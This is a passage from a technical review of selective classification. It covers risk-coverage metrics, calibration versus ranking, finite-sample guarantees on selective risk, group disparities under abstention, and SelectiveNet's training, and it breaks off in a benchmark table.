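To compare many methods, researchers usually reduce the curve to the area under it, the AURC, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, write it for n test cases as a plain average:

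AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n,

where Rₖ is the selective risk on the k most confident cases. Here it is for five cases, of which the classifier gets the third and the fifth wrong.

| Place in the confidence order | Answer | Selective risk so far | Selective risk in the oracle's order | Errors so far as a share of all five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
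| 3 | wrong | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 4 | right | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Average | | 0.197 | 0.130 | 0.160 |

The AURC is 0.197. The oracle's order would give 0.130, and the difference is the excess AURC:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC of the oracle = 0.067.

The excess only partly achieves its purpose, which is to remove the effect of accuracy and leave only the quality of the ordering. In the 1,000-case example, the AURC is about 0.030 and the oracle's is about 0.007, so roughly three quarters of the area is "excess" even though the posteriors are exact. The excess also still depends on accuracy. A model with accuracy a that orders its cases at random has an expected excess AURC of −a ln a, which is 0.11 at 88.5% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%, although the two orderings are equally uninformative.

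Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC itself. Selective risk, they argue, suits a patient whose case the model has already answered and who wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. When researchers compare whole systems across all thresholds, no case has been accepted yet, and the relevant quantity is the chance that a case gets an answer and the answer is wrong. They call this the generalized risk:

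generalized risk = errors among answered cases / all cases.

This is the error share that Chow plotted in 1970, and the last column of the table shows it. The area under it is the AUGRC. When every error counts the same, it has a closed form:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here AUROC_f is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six such pairs in the five-case example, so AUGRC = (1/6)(0.24) + 0.08 = 0.12. The table's 0.160 is the average of the five heights, whereas 0.12 is the area under straight lines that join the points, starting from zero. Traub and colleagues also interpret AUGRC as the chance that, of two cases drawn at random, both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence, but by their formula it is half that chance.

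### Why two models can swap places

An error in place k raises Rₖ and every later term, so its weight in AURC is 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n. For five cases, ordered from most to least confident, the weights are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20 in AURC and 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the plain-average version of AUGRC. With 10,000 cases, an error on the most confident case has a weight of 9.8 in AURC, which is nearly ten times the average weight, compared with twice the average in AUGRC.

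That difference can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose each model makes five predictions, with model A's errors in places 1 and 5 and model B's in places 2 and 3. Both have 60% accuracy.

| | AURC | AUGRC (plain average) | Right-wrong pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, errors in places 1 and 5 | 0.497 | 0.24 | 3 of 6 |
| Model B, errors in places 2 and 3 | 0.413 | 0.28 | 2 of 6 |

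Model B wins on AURC and model A wins on AUGRC. A has one terrible mistake at the top and is otherwise better sorted.

Traub and colleagues found the same thing in real data. On the CIFAR-10 test images (small photographs in ten classes), one method had both higher accuracy and better ordering than another, yet the other had the better AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446, caused the reversal. The four most confident produced visible peaks in the curve at coverages up to about 27%. Among the most confident errors, the researchers found images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may have penalised some correct predictions.

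They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, resampling each test set 500 times to check that the rankings were stable. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. This is good evidence that the choice of measure matters in practice, but it doesn't show which measure is better. Luo and colleagues, who train language models on a version of AURC, think the heavy weight on confident cases is sensible because the model still answers those cases as the threshold rises. Someone who will use only the model's most confident answers has reason to agree with them. For general comparisons, AUGRC seems the safer choice because its value doesn't depend heavily on a few images that may be mislabelled.

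Published AURC values are also hard to compare, even when two papers use the same data, because the area can be calculated in different ways. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) state that they join the points with straight lines, start at a coverage of 1/n instead of zero, and divide by the width of that range. In the five-case example, this gives 0.196, close to the plain average of 0.197, but leaving out the division gives 0.157.

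With a test set of about 183 images, as in each of their five folds, the choice of divisor changes the result by only half a percent. The treatment of the first point can matter more. A plain average gives R₁ twice the weight it gets from joining the points with straight lines. If the most confident answer is wrong, the extra weight adds about 0.003, which is more than their better model's whole AURC of 0.0022.

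The method of combining the folds made the largest difference. For a single network, the average of the five per-fold AURCs was 0.0045, but pooling all the test predictions gave 0.0072. Each fold had its own rescaling of the confidence scores, so the pooled scores weren't quite comparable. Albzour and Lam also cite a warning by Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, that an AURC from a finite sample can be biased and variable. This is a particular worry with a total of 917 images.

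### Good order is not the same as calibration

The curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores preserves that ranking, so it doesn't change the curve, the AURC or the AUGRC. But it can change where on the curve a particular score value falls.

The overconfident model from the previous section, for example, has the same curve as the exact posteriors. But at Chow's threshold of 0.80, it has 100% coverage and 11.5% risk, while the exact posteriors have 80% coverage and 4.4% risk.

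The reverse can also happen. A model that is right on 88.5% of the 1,000 cases and gives each one a confidence of 0.885 is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't separate easy cases from hard ones, so its curve is flat at 11.5%. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective prediction. This is true for ranking cases, but not for applying Chow's threshold.

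In Albzour and Lam's Pap smear study, averaging two small image networks improved the order of the confidences but made calibration worse. The task was to tell normal from abnormal cells. Compared with a single network, the average cut the AURC by about half, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and lowered it in all five folds. But the calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.025 to 0.034. They explain that averaging pulls confidences towards the middle, which hurts calibration, but also lowers the confidence of occasional mistakes that either network makes with high confidence, which helps the order. That is plausible, though they tested only one pair of networks.

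The most common way to improve calibration, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw class scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, this can't change how one model ranks its cases by confidence. With three or more it can, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows. One case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the classifier accepts the first case before the second. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. Raising T shrinks the gaps between scores, which lowers the top probability more in the first case, where both other scores are a full point below the top, than in the second, where one was already almost equal to it. Rabanser and Papernot expect such reversals to be rare and the gains from them small.

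They also say that isotonic regression and histogram binning, two other repairs, preserve the order because neither reverses it. But as they partly acknowledge a few paragraphs later, this needs qualifying. Binning gives all cases in a bin the same score, so the order within the bin is lost and the choice among those cases becomes random. Only a strictly increasing rescaling leaves the whole curve unchanged.

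### Rabanser and Papernot's five sources of the gap

If calibration often does little to the curve, what would bring it closer to the oracle? Rabanser and Papernot define the gap at a given coverage as the oracle's selective accuracy minus the model's. They attribute it to five sources:

- Bayes noise, the randomness in the true class that the features can't explain
- approximation error, when the model is too simple to find the best answer
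- ranking error, when the confidence score puts cases in the wrong order
- statistical noise from a finite test set
- everything else, mainly imperfect training and a shift between training data and test data

According to the main theorem, which covers two classes, the gap is at most the sum of the Bayes, approximation and ranking terms, plus a statistical term for a finite test set. The proof does not support this bound, which is false as stated.

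If all cases look alike and 40% of them belong to class 1, a classifier that always answers "class 1" has an accuracy of 0.4. At 40% coverage the oracle is always right and the classifier is right 40% of the time, so the gap is 0.6. The Bayes term is the error rate of the best possible guess, "class 0", which is 0.4. The ranking term is 0 because every case has the same chance of being right. The approximation term is the average distance between the chance that the answer is right and the chance that the true class is 1. These chances are equal when the answer is "class 1", so this term is also 0, even though the classifier always picks the less likely class. The terms therefore sum to 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the gap.

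The proof has two errors. First, it assumes that a classifier with accuracy *a* must be certain to be right on at least a fraction *a* of the cases, but the classifier in the 1,000-case example has 88.5% accuracy and no certain cases. Second, the proof tries to account for the remainder with a quantity that is always zero.

A natural repair is to define the approximation term as the chance that the best guess is right minus the chance that the model's answer is right. The Bayes and approximation terms then add up to exactly the selective risk. The gap can never exceed the selective risk, because the oracle's accuracy can't exceed 1, so the inequality holds even without the ranking term. A designer can therefore no longer use the sum to tell where the gap came from.

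One line of the proof correctly splits the gap between the oracle and the model exactly into noise and ranking error. The ideal order sorts cases by their true chance of being answered correctly. The gap between the oracle and this order comes from noise, and the gap between this order and the model's order is ranking error. In the worked example, the whole 4.4-point gap at 80% coverage is noise.

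Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap directly in experiments, so these results don't depend on the theorem. They varied one thing at a time, first on a synthetic problem with two interlocking crescents of points and then on images. The gap was larger for simpler models and for noisier data, including photographs on which human labellers disagreed. It also grew as they corrupted test images more severely, and the curve fell short of the oracle when they tested a cancer-detection model on slides from a different hospital. Temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap, while averaging five separately trained networks shrank it the most.

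They report figures from tests of two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open language model, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exams in many subjects).

| | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC as a share of that of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
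| MMLU, 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The third column shows that the larger model has a smaller excess AURC. The last column divides each value by −a ln a, the expected excess for a random order at that accuracy. On that scale, the larger model ranks its answers no better than the smaller one. Its excess AURC is smaller because it makes fewer errors.

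The same caution applies to the test of noise, which split MMLU questions by how far people and language models agreed on them. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Ranking answers at random gives an expected excess AURC of at most 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy, so the confidence score may have been close to useless on the noisiest quarter. But these figures don't show whether the questions had no clear answer or were just hard, since either can cause disagreement.

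A more useful diagnostic is to train a small second network to predict when the first one will be wrong. If it predicts the errors better than the model's own confidence does, the features contain information that could improve the ranking. On CIFAR-10 the second network was barely better than the model's confidence. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs it was considerably better, except when the first model was an average of five networks. Rabanser and Papernot also give a proof that this advantage bounds the ranking error, but the proof drops a factor of 1/c, which is large at low coverage. The test is still a sensible way to check whether the ranking can be improved.

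### When a user needs one threshold

A bank whose clerks can check a fifth of its cheques will run its classifier at 80% coverage. It needs to know the selective risk at that coverage, which is 4.4% in the worked example, and the score at which to set the threshold. An AURC of 0.030 doesn't provide the risk or the threshold, and 3.0% is not the error rate at 50%, 80% or 100% coverage.

The model with the smaller area can even be the worse choice. Model B above has the lower AURC, but a user who wants three answers out of five gets two wrong from B and one wrong from A. Traub and colleagues recommend using the area when developing methods and the selective risk at a fixed threshold for a particular application. Where part of the coverage range is irrelevant, they suggest taking the area over the rest. The peaks that lowered one CIFAR-10 model's ranking were below 27% coverage, and few users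 would want a system that rejects more than 73% of its inputs.

In the combined list of 917 Pap smear predictions, the averaged networks made no errors until 72.8% coverage, against 18.3% for the single network. Each figure depends on the position of one image, the most confident mistake. At full coverage, the averaged networks made fewer errors than the single network (25 against 31) but missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10). AURC doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a missed abnormality and a false alarm alike. Albzour and Lam say a curve that weights errors by their clinical consequences would be the right tool, and they leave it for later work.

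## What a guarantee on selective risk proves, and under which assumptions

The selective risk on a test set is an estimate. A threshold that gave 1% errors on last month's cheques may give 2% on next month's because last month's sample happened to contain few difficult ones. A bank that wants to keep its error rate below 2% needs a bound that covers future cheques, and the probability that the bound is false.

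### Zero errors when some rule is always right

In the noise-free setting of El-Yaniv and Wiener, a learner has a finite set of candidate rules, one of which is always right. It discards every rule that gets a training case wrong and answers only where all the remaining rules agree. Since it never discards the rule that is always right, every answer it gives is correct.

No other method that is certain to make no errors can answer more cases. If another method answers a case on which two of the remaining rules disagree, its answer contradicts at least one of them, and either rule could be the true one because both fit all the data.

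The price is coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |F| is the number of candidate rules (or the number of distinct possible cases, if that is smaller).

The proof starts with any group of rules that all agree on at most a share 1 − ε of future cases. The learner can keep the whole group only if every training case falls where its rules all agree, because a case on which two rules disagree eliminates one of them. The chance that every training case does so is at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|F| groups, so the chance of ending up with any such group is at most 2^|F| (1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most 2^|F| e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

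With 100 rules, 1,000 training cases and δ = 5%, coverage is at least 1 − (69.3 + 3.0)/1,000, or 92.8%. With 10,000 rules the bound is below zero, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner will answer anything. A learner that instead answers every case, using any one of the remaining rules, has an error rate of at most (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/m, which is 0.8% with 100 rules and 1.2% with 10,000. Removing that last percent of error can therefore require rejecting a large share of cases.

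El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in general. In their example, each rule classifies exactly one kind of case as positive and all others as negative. Until the learner sees a positive case, each training case eliminates at most one rule, and the learner has to abstain on every kind it hasn't seen.

Many useful sets of rules are infinite, such as all the straight lines that could separate two classes of points, and for these coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed two classes on arcs that bulge towards each other. Between two neighbouring training cases, the arc bulges slightly past the straight line that joins them, so some line that fits all the training data puts that stretch in the wrong class. The learner then has to abstain on every new case, however many training cases it has.

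Coverage approaches 100% as the sample size m grows if the features follow a mixture of a fixed number of bell-shaped distributions. But with d features, the gap between the guaranteed coverage and 100% scales as (log m)^(d²)/m. With ten features, the numerator is log m to the hundredth power, so the bound is useless at any realistic sample size.

Noisy labels break the argument much earlier. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that the true rule fits all 1,000 training labels is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The learner will almost certainly discard the true rule, and the remaining rules, if any, can agree on a wrong answer. A similar failure can happen without noise if the true rule was never in the set. When the features leave the class uncertain, as with a blot halfway between a 3 and an 8, no rule is always right.

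For the noisy case, El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore set a weaker goal in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, to match the best rule in the set on the answered cases. They proved that, under a condition on the noise, a learner can do this with an abstention region that shrinks as the data grow. The strategy has to find the rule with the fewest training errors, which is often too hard to compute. The guarantee is also relative to the best rule, so if that rule is wrong on 10% of the answered cases, the learner is too.

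### An exact bound for one threshold

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) accept some chance that their guarantee fails, which lets them avoid any assumption about the classification rules. They start with a trained classifier of any quality, a confidence score, a labelled sample not used in training, a target risk r\*, and a failure probability δ. They aim to find a confidence threshold whose true selective risk exceeds r\* with probability less than δ.

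Consider a single threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the labelled sample. The classifier answers n of the labelled cases at this threshold and gets k of them wrong. If its true selective risk is b, then k behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability b. The upper bound is the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ, with the sum running from j = 0 to k,

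where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer. At any larger b, a result as good as the observed one would have a chance below δ.

With 5 errors in 500 answers, the observed risk is 1%. At δ = 5%, the equation gives b of about 2.1%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the true selective risk is at most 2.1%. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, so the bank needs 299 error-free answers to claim a risk of at most 1% and 2,995 to claim at most 0.1%.

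The 95% guarantee leaves a 5% chance of drawing a misleadingly good labelled sample. It doesn't mean that 95% of cheques are safe. A bank that draws such a sample will exceed its limit for as long as it keeps the threshold. If it certifies a new threshold every month from a fresh sample, each time at 5%, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year can reach 46%.

### Searching for the threshold

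A bank usually wants the lowest threshold that meets its target, which means trying several. Each one it tries is another chance for a threshold to appear to meet the target by luck. The standard remedy is to divide δ among the thresholds, because the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing. If ten thresholds share the 5% equally, each gets 0.5%, and the bound for 5 errors in 500 rises from 2.1% to 2.8%.

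| Errors among labelled answers | One threshold | Ten thresholds share the 5% | A thousand share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 500 | 2.1% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 50 in 5,000 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The observed risk is 1% in both rows. Extra thresholds are expensive with a small sample and fairly cheap with a large one.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, uses a binary search to limit the number of thresholds it tests. It sorts the m labelled cases by confidence and starts with the threshold in the middle. If the risk bound there is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, to answer more cases; otherwise it tries a higher one. The search takes about log₂ m steps, or ten for 1,000 labelled cases, and each step gets an equal share of δ. The algorithm returns the last threshold and its bound.

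The guarantee applies to this bound, not to the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the bound can end up far from the target if the confidence score ranks cases very badly.

The proof also has a gap. It treats the threshold at each step as fixed before seeing the data, but the errors at the first step determine which threshold the second step tries. With 1,000 labelled cases, the search could end up at any of about 1,000 thresholds, although it visits only ten. The algorithm may still fail no more often than δ, but the proof doesn't establish this. A safe alternative is to choose a short list of thresholds before looking at the labelled sample and divide δ among them. With ten on the list, the 2.8% in the table is justified.

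### The 2017 results

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers with δ = 0.1%. They used half of each standard evaluation set to choose the threshold and the other half to check it. Each half had about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and about 25,000 for ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes. The networks were VGG-16 for the two CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and the confidence score was the network's highest class probability. In the "top-5" version of ImageNet, an answer is right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. The table shows the coverage on the second half.

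| Target risk | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, top-1 | ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | – | – | 38.1% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% | 59.4% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% | 88.5% |
| 10% | – | 59.5% | 65.0% | – |
| 25% | – | 88.3% | 96.1% | – |

The error rate on the second half was below the target in all the tests. This is encouraging, but many of the tests reuse the same images and network, so they are far from independent.

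But the published bounds are tighter than the formula allows. The best-known result is a 2% top-5 error with 99.9% confidence at almost 60% coverage. The network classified about 14,850 images from the first half and got 1.81% wrong. For those counts, with δ shared among 15 steps, the binomial equation gives a bound of about 2.3%, not 2.0%. If the true risk were exactly 2%, an error rate this low would occur in about one sample in twenty. Other rows of the tables have the same problem. The error on the second half was 1.89%, so the threshold may well have met its target, but the method doesn't establish this with 99.9% confidence. A correct calculation would have required a stricter threshold and given lower coverage.

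These networks are also old. The ResNet-50 in the table was wrong about one time in four at nearly full coverage, while a later version with the same name is wrong about one time in five. A more accurate network can keep more coverage at the same target, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how steeply coverage falls as the target gets stricter.

### Two extensions from 2026

An operator can't tell from a certificate for selective risk alone how often the system will answer. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, give a single certificate that bounds selective risk from above and both coverage and average utility from below. Each answer adds some value to the utility, and each abstention subtracts a fixed amount.

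Thresholds can be chosen from the data by splitting it into three parts. The first trains the model, the second fixes a list of candidate settings, and the third, used once, certifies them. Because the list is fixed before the third part is used, the proof can divide δ among all the settings and let the operator pick the best one that passes.

Their risk test avoids dividing by the number of answers, which itself varies by chance. For each case they calculate

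Z = A(L − α),

where A is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, L is the loss and α the target risk. With a target of 5%, a wrong answer contributes 0.95, a right answer −0.05 and an abstention 0. The average of Z is negative exactly when the selective risk is below 5%. The certificate requires the observed average plus a safety margin to be at most zero.

The earlier cheque reader gave 900 answers and made 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and its average Z is −0.035. With 35 candidate settings and δ = 5%, the safety margin is about 0.040, so the setting fails even though the observed risk of 1.1% is far below the target. With 2,000 cases in the same proportions, the margin shrinks to about 0.023 and the setting passes. The exact binomial method, shared among 35 thresholds, would give an upper bound on the risk of about 2.6% from the first 1,000 cases alone. Yu and Liu's method needs more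 cases for right-or-wrong answers because it also allows losses with any value in a range, such as the share of pixels a model mislabels in a photograph.

At the same settings, certifying that coverage is at least 50% requires about 640 labelled cases, and lowering that limit to 1% requires about 32,000.

When no setting passes, the procedure returns "infeasible". In 480 runs on synthetic data, only 150 produced a certificate, and none of them violated it. On photographs from the COCO collection, Yu and Liu certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than they could with a simpler bound that uses only the range of the loss. On another collection, ADE20K, the simpler bound did better.

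In the other extension, Jürgens and colleagues applied the 2017 algorithm to their models for identifying molecules from mass spectra. They chose the threshold on half of the 17,556 test spectra and set δ = 0.1%. When an answer counted as correct if the true molecule was among the top 20 candidates, the algorithm kept up to 87% of the spectra at a target risk of 50%. The gain is small, because the model's error at full coverage was only about 52%. On the other half of the spectra, the error stayed below the target at every level they tried.

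Those 17,556 spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, an average of nearly six each. The binomial formula assumes that errors on different spectra are independent, but a model that misidentifies one spectrum of a molecule is likely to misidentify others. This clustering makes the observed risk more variable than the formula predicts. If the two halves share molecules, the check on the second half is also less independent than it looks.

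### Coverage can collapse

A classifier can easily meet a limit on selective risk by answering almost nothing. In the 2017 results, lowering the risk target from 10% to 2% cut coverage from about 60% to 21% on CIFAR-100 and from 65% to 26% on ImageNet top-1.

Jürgens and colleagues found an even steeper fall. When only an exact match counted, their model was right on about 13% of spectra, and the algorithm could certify only a small subset. They attribute this to the task rather than the confidence score, because any valid procedure has to abstain on most cases when most answers are wrong. This is correct when the target risk is well below the base error rate, so a risk guarantee can't make up for a weak model.

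A small labelled sample can have the same effect as a weak model. In Yu and Liu's synthetic runs, 4 of the 16 configurations succeeded in every run, and all four used 25,000 certification cases. Another four, with 5,000 cases, succeeded in about a quarter of the runs, and the other eight never succeeded.

### The limit is an average

Selective risk is an average over all the answered cases, so a 5% limit allows a 10% chance of error on some of them, as in the earlier example with three groups of cheques. The limit also allows a much higher error rate for a particular group of people.

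Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five image and text datasets. Abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The problem was worst where a model could rely on a misleading shortcut. In one dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. A model that relies on the background can be confidently wrong about a waterbird in front of trees, and raising the confidence threshold won't remove such mistakes.

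An invented example shows how this fits under a valid limit. The threshold is one that answers 850 of 1,000 cases.

| | Cases | Errors if the model answers all | Cases answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 900 | 36 (4.0%) | 800 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Minority group | 100 | 55 (55%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 91 (9.1%) | 850 | 39 (4.6%) |

Overall risk falls by half, to below 5%, while the minority group's risk rises from 55% to 70%. A large enough labelled sample would be sufficient to certify, correctly, that overall risk at this threshold is at most 5%.

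Jones and colleagues also proved when this happens, under assumptions about how a group's margins are distributed. The margin is the model's confidence, with a minus sign for wrong answers. If the distribution is symmetric and satisfies a condition on its shape, abstaining more often steadily helps a group whose accuracy at full coverage is above 50% and steadily hurts a group whose accuracy is below 50%. As a remedy, they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before adding abstention, and in their experiments abstaining then improved every group.

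A designer can also apply the binomial bound to each group separately, using labelled cases from every group and giving each a share of δ. If ten groups split a δ of 5% equally, a group needs 104 error-free answers before the designer can claim a risk of at most 5% for it, so a rare group may not supply enough data. The designer also has to know which groups matter, because the guarantee covers only the groups that were named.

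### When the data shift

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume independent draws from one distribution. Jürgens and colleagues assume exchangeability, which means that swapping labelled and future cases would not change any probabilities.

A change in the mix of cases is enough to break the assumption, even if the classifier remains equally accurate on each kind. In the example with three groups, the classifier answers 500 easy cases and 300 middle ones and is expected to make 35 errors, a rate of 4.4%. Suppose worn printing turns 200 of the easy cheques into middle ones. The classifier is now expected to make 3 errors on 300 easy cases and 50 on 500 middle ones, a rate of 6.6%, so a 5% certificate no longer holds. Coverage is still 80%, so a bank that monitors only its abstention rate would not detect the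 problem.

Real shifts can be worse, because they may also make the classifier less accurate or its confidence less informative. Rabanser and Papernot's cancer-detection model, for instance, fell short of the oracle curve on slides from a different hospital. A threshold certified at the first hospital would have no guarantee at the second.

Every candidate list in the molecule benchmark includes the true molecule, but a chemist who measures a substance that no database contains will get a list of only wrong candidates. Jürgens and colleagues name this as an open problem. Because of this shift, the guarantee for a threshold calibrated on the benchmark does not cover such a substance, and the model may assign high confidence to a wrong candidate.

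Yu and Liu make no claim about shifted data. They ran their certificate ten times on ImageNet-V2, a second set of test photographs for the same classes, and found no violations. But the labelled sample had 25,000 cases, fewer than the roughly 32,000 their theorem requires, so the test provides little evidence about the guarantee.

The bound also holds only for one fixed classifier with one fixed score, so if the bank retrains the model on the clerks' corrections, it needs a new labelled sample. The corrections themselves are a poor substitute, because they cover only the cheques on which the machine abstained. The sample has to include cheques that the machine would have answered, and the bank has to pay for checking them.

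### The cases it doesn't answer

Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest medicine as an obvious use, with human experts handling the rejected cases. At a 2% target on CIFAR-100, the model would answer about 2,130 of 10,000 cases, with at most about 43 errors, and leave about 7,870 to the experts. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many of those the experts get right. Bounding the whole system's error rate would also require the experts' error rate on the rejected cases, which a labelled sample of the model's answers doesn't provide.

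Yu and Liu's utility limit assigns a fixed penalty to each abstained case, so it doesn't account for mistakes by the person who then decides it.

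## Benchmark tests of confidence scores and trained abstention

A guarantee on selective risk can hold for any confidence score, but a score that ranks cases poorly leaves little coverage. Researchers have therefore tried to extract better scores from ordinary classifiers or to train networks to abstain.

### Scores from an ordinary classifier

A neural network classifier ends with one raw score per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these numbers, here 0.84. It requires no extra computation, and using it amounts to applying Chow's rule with an estimated posterior in place of the true one. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues,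 2024), the main worry is that this score can be high for mistakes as well as for correct answers.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs each case through the network many times. If the outputs vary a lot from run to run, the confidence is low. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, used 100 runs per image with half the units off, so each answer took about 100 times the computation of a single run.

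A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its confidence score can be computed in several ways. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) averages the networks' outputs and then takes the highest class probability. Pugnana and colleagues define one of their scores as the average of each network's top probability. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and two networks give "cat" 0.9 while a third gives "dog" 0.9. The first score is 0.63, and the second is 0.9, the same as if all three had agreed. Only the first reflects the disagreement, so results for "ensembles" depend on which score the researchers used.

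Copies of a network saved during training, called checkpoints, can also be used to score confidence. *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) ranks each case by how late in training the checkpoints still disagreed with the final answer. With 50 checkpoints, an image that every checkpoint from the tenth onwards labels "ship" gets a high confidence, while an image that switches between "ship" and "bird" until the forty-fifth gets a low one, even if the final network gives both the same top probability. The method doesn't change the network or its training, but it requires storing the checkpoints and running every new case through each of them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), an overview of the field, lists a related method that takes the confidence from an earlier checkpoint.

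### How SelectiveNet learns to abstain

Ordinary training prepares a network to answer every case. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought this was wasteful for a network that will answer only 80% of them. They imagine an exam with ten questions, one per topic, from which students choose five to answer. They expect Alice, who studies the five easiest topics, to do better than Bob, who studies all ten.

SelectiveNet is their attempt to train a network like Alice. A shared body of layers turns an image into a list of features, and three small output parts, called heads, use those features:

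- The prediction head, f, gives the class probabilities.
- The selection head, g, gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers when it is above a threshold.
- The auxiliary head, h, also gives class probabilities, but it operates only during training.

For a target coverage c, training minimizes

α · [ Σ ℓ(fᵢ) gᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ · max(0, c − ḡ)² ] + (1 − α) · (average of ℓ(hᵢ) over all cases),

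where ℓ is an ordinary classification loss on case i and ḡ is the average of g. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32.

The fraction in the brackets is the selective risk, with g as the weight of each case. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. With g at 1 for all of them, the fraction is 0.6. Setting g to 0 for the last image lowers it to 0.13, and dropping the third image as well lowers it to 0.1. The coverage penalty applies only when coverage falls below the target. If the target is 75%, answering three of the four images adds no penalty, but answering only two adds 32 × 0.25² = 2.0, far more than the reduction in risk.

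The auxiliary head addresses a problem early in training. An image with g near zero has almost no weight in the fraction, so the prediction head hardly learns from it. Because the features are still crude at this stage, the network may drop the wrong images and overfit the rest. The auxiliary loss counts every image equally, so the shared body keeps learning from all of them. This explanation is plausible, but Geifman and El-Yaniv report no error rates for a network trained without the auxiliary head, so we don't know how much the head matters.

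Coverage on new images can differ from the target. Networks trained for 70% and 95% coverage of CIFAR-10 answered 77% and 91% of the test images. A softmax threshold chosen on the training images did worse, giving 60% coverage when the target was 70%, probably because networks are more confident on images they have trained on. Choosing the threshold on separate images corrects both problems, and these images need no labels because coverage doesn't depend on the true class. With 5,000 such images, coverage is within about 2 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence, according to the paper's formula.

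### The 2019 results

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with the top softmax probability and Monte Carlo dropout, using the same VGG-16 architecture for all three. The SVHN dataset contains photographs of house numbers. Each figure is the selective risk in percent, averaged over repeated training runs.

| Test images | Coverage | SelectiveNet | Top softmax | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
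| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 4.16 | 4.55 | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| SVHN | 95% | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| SVHN | 80% | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
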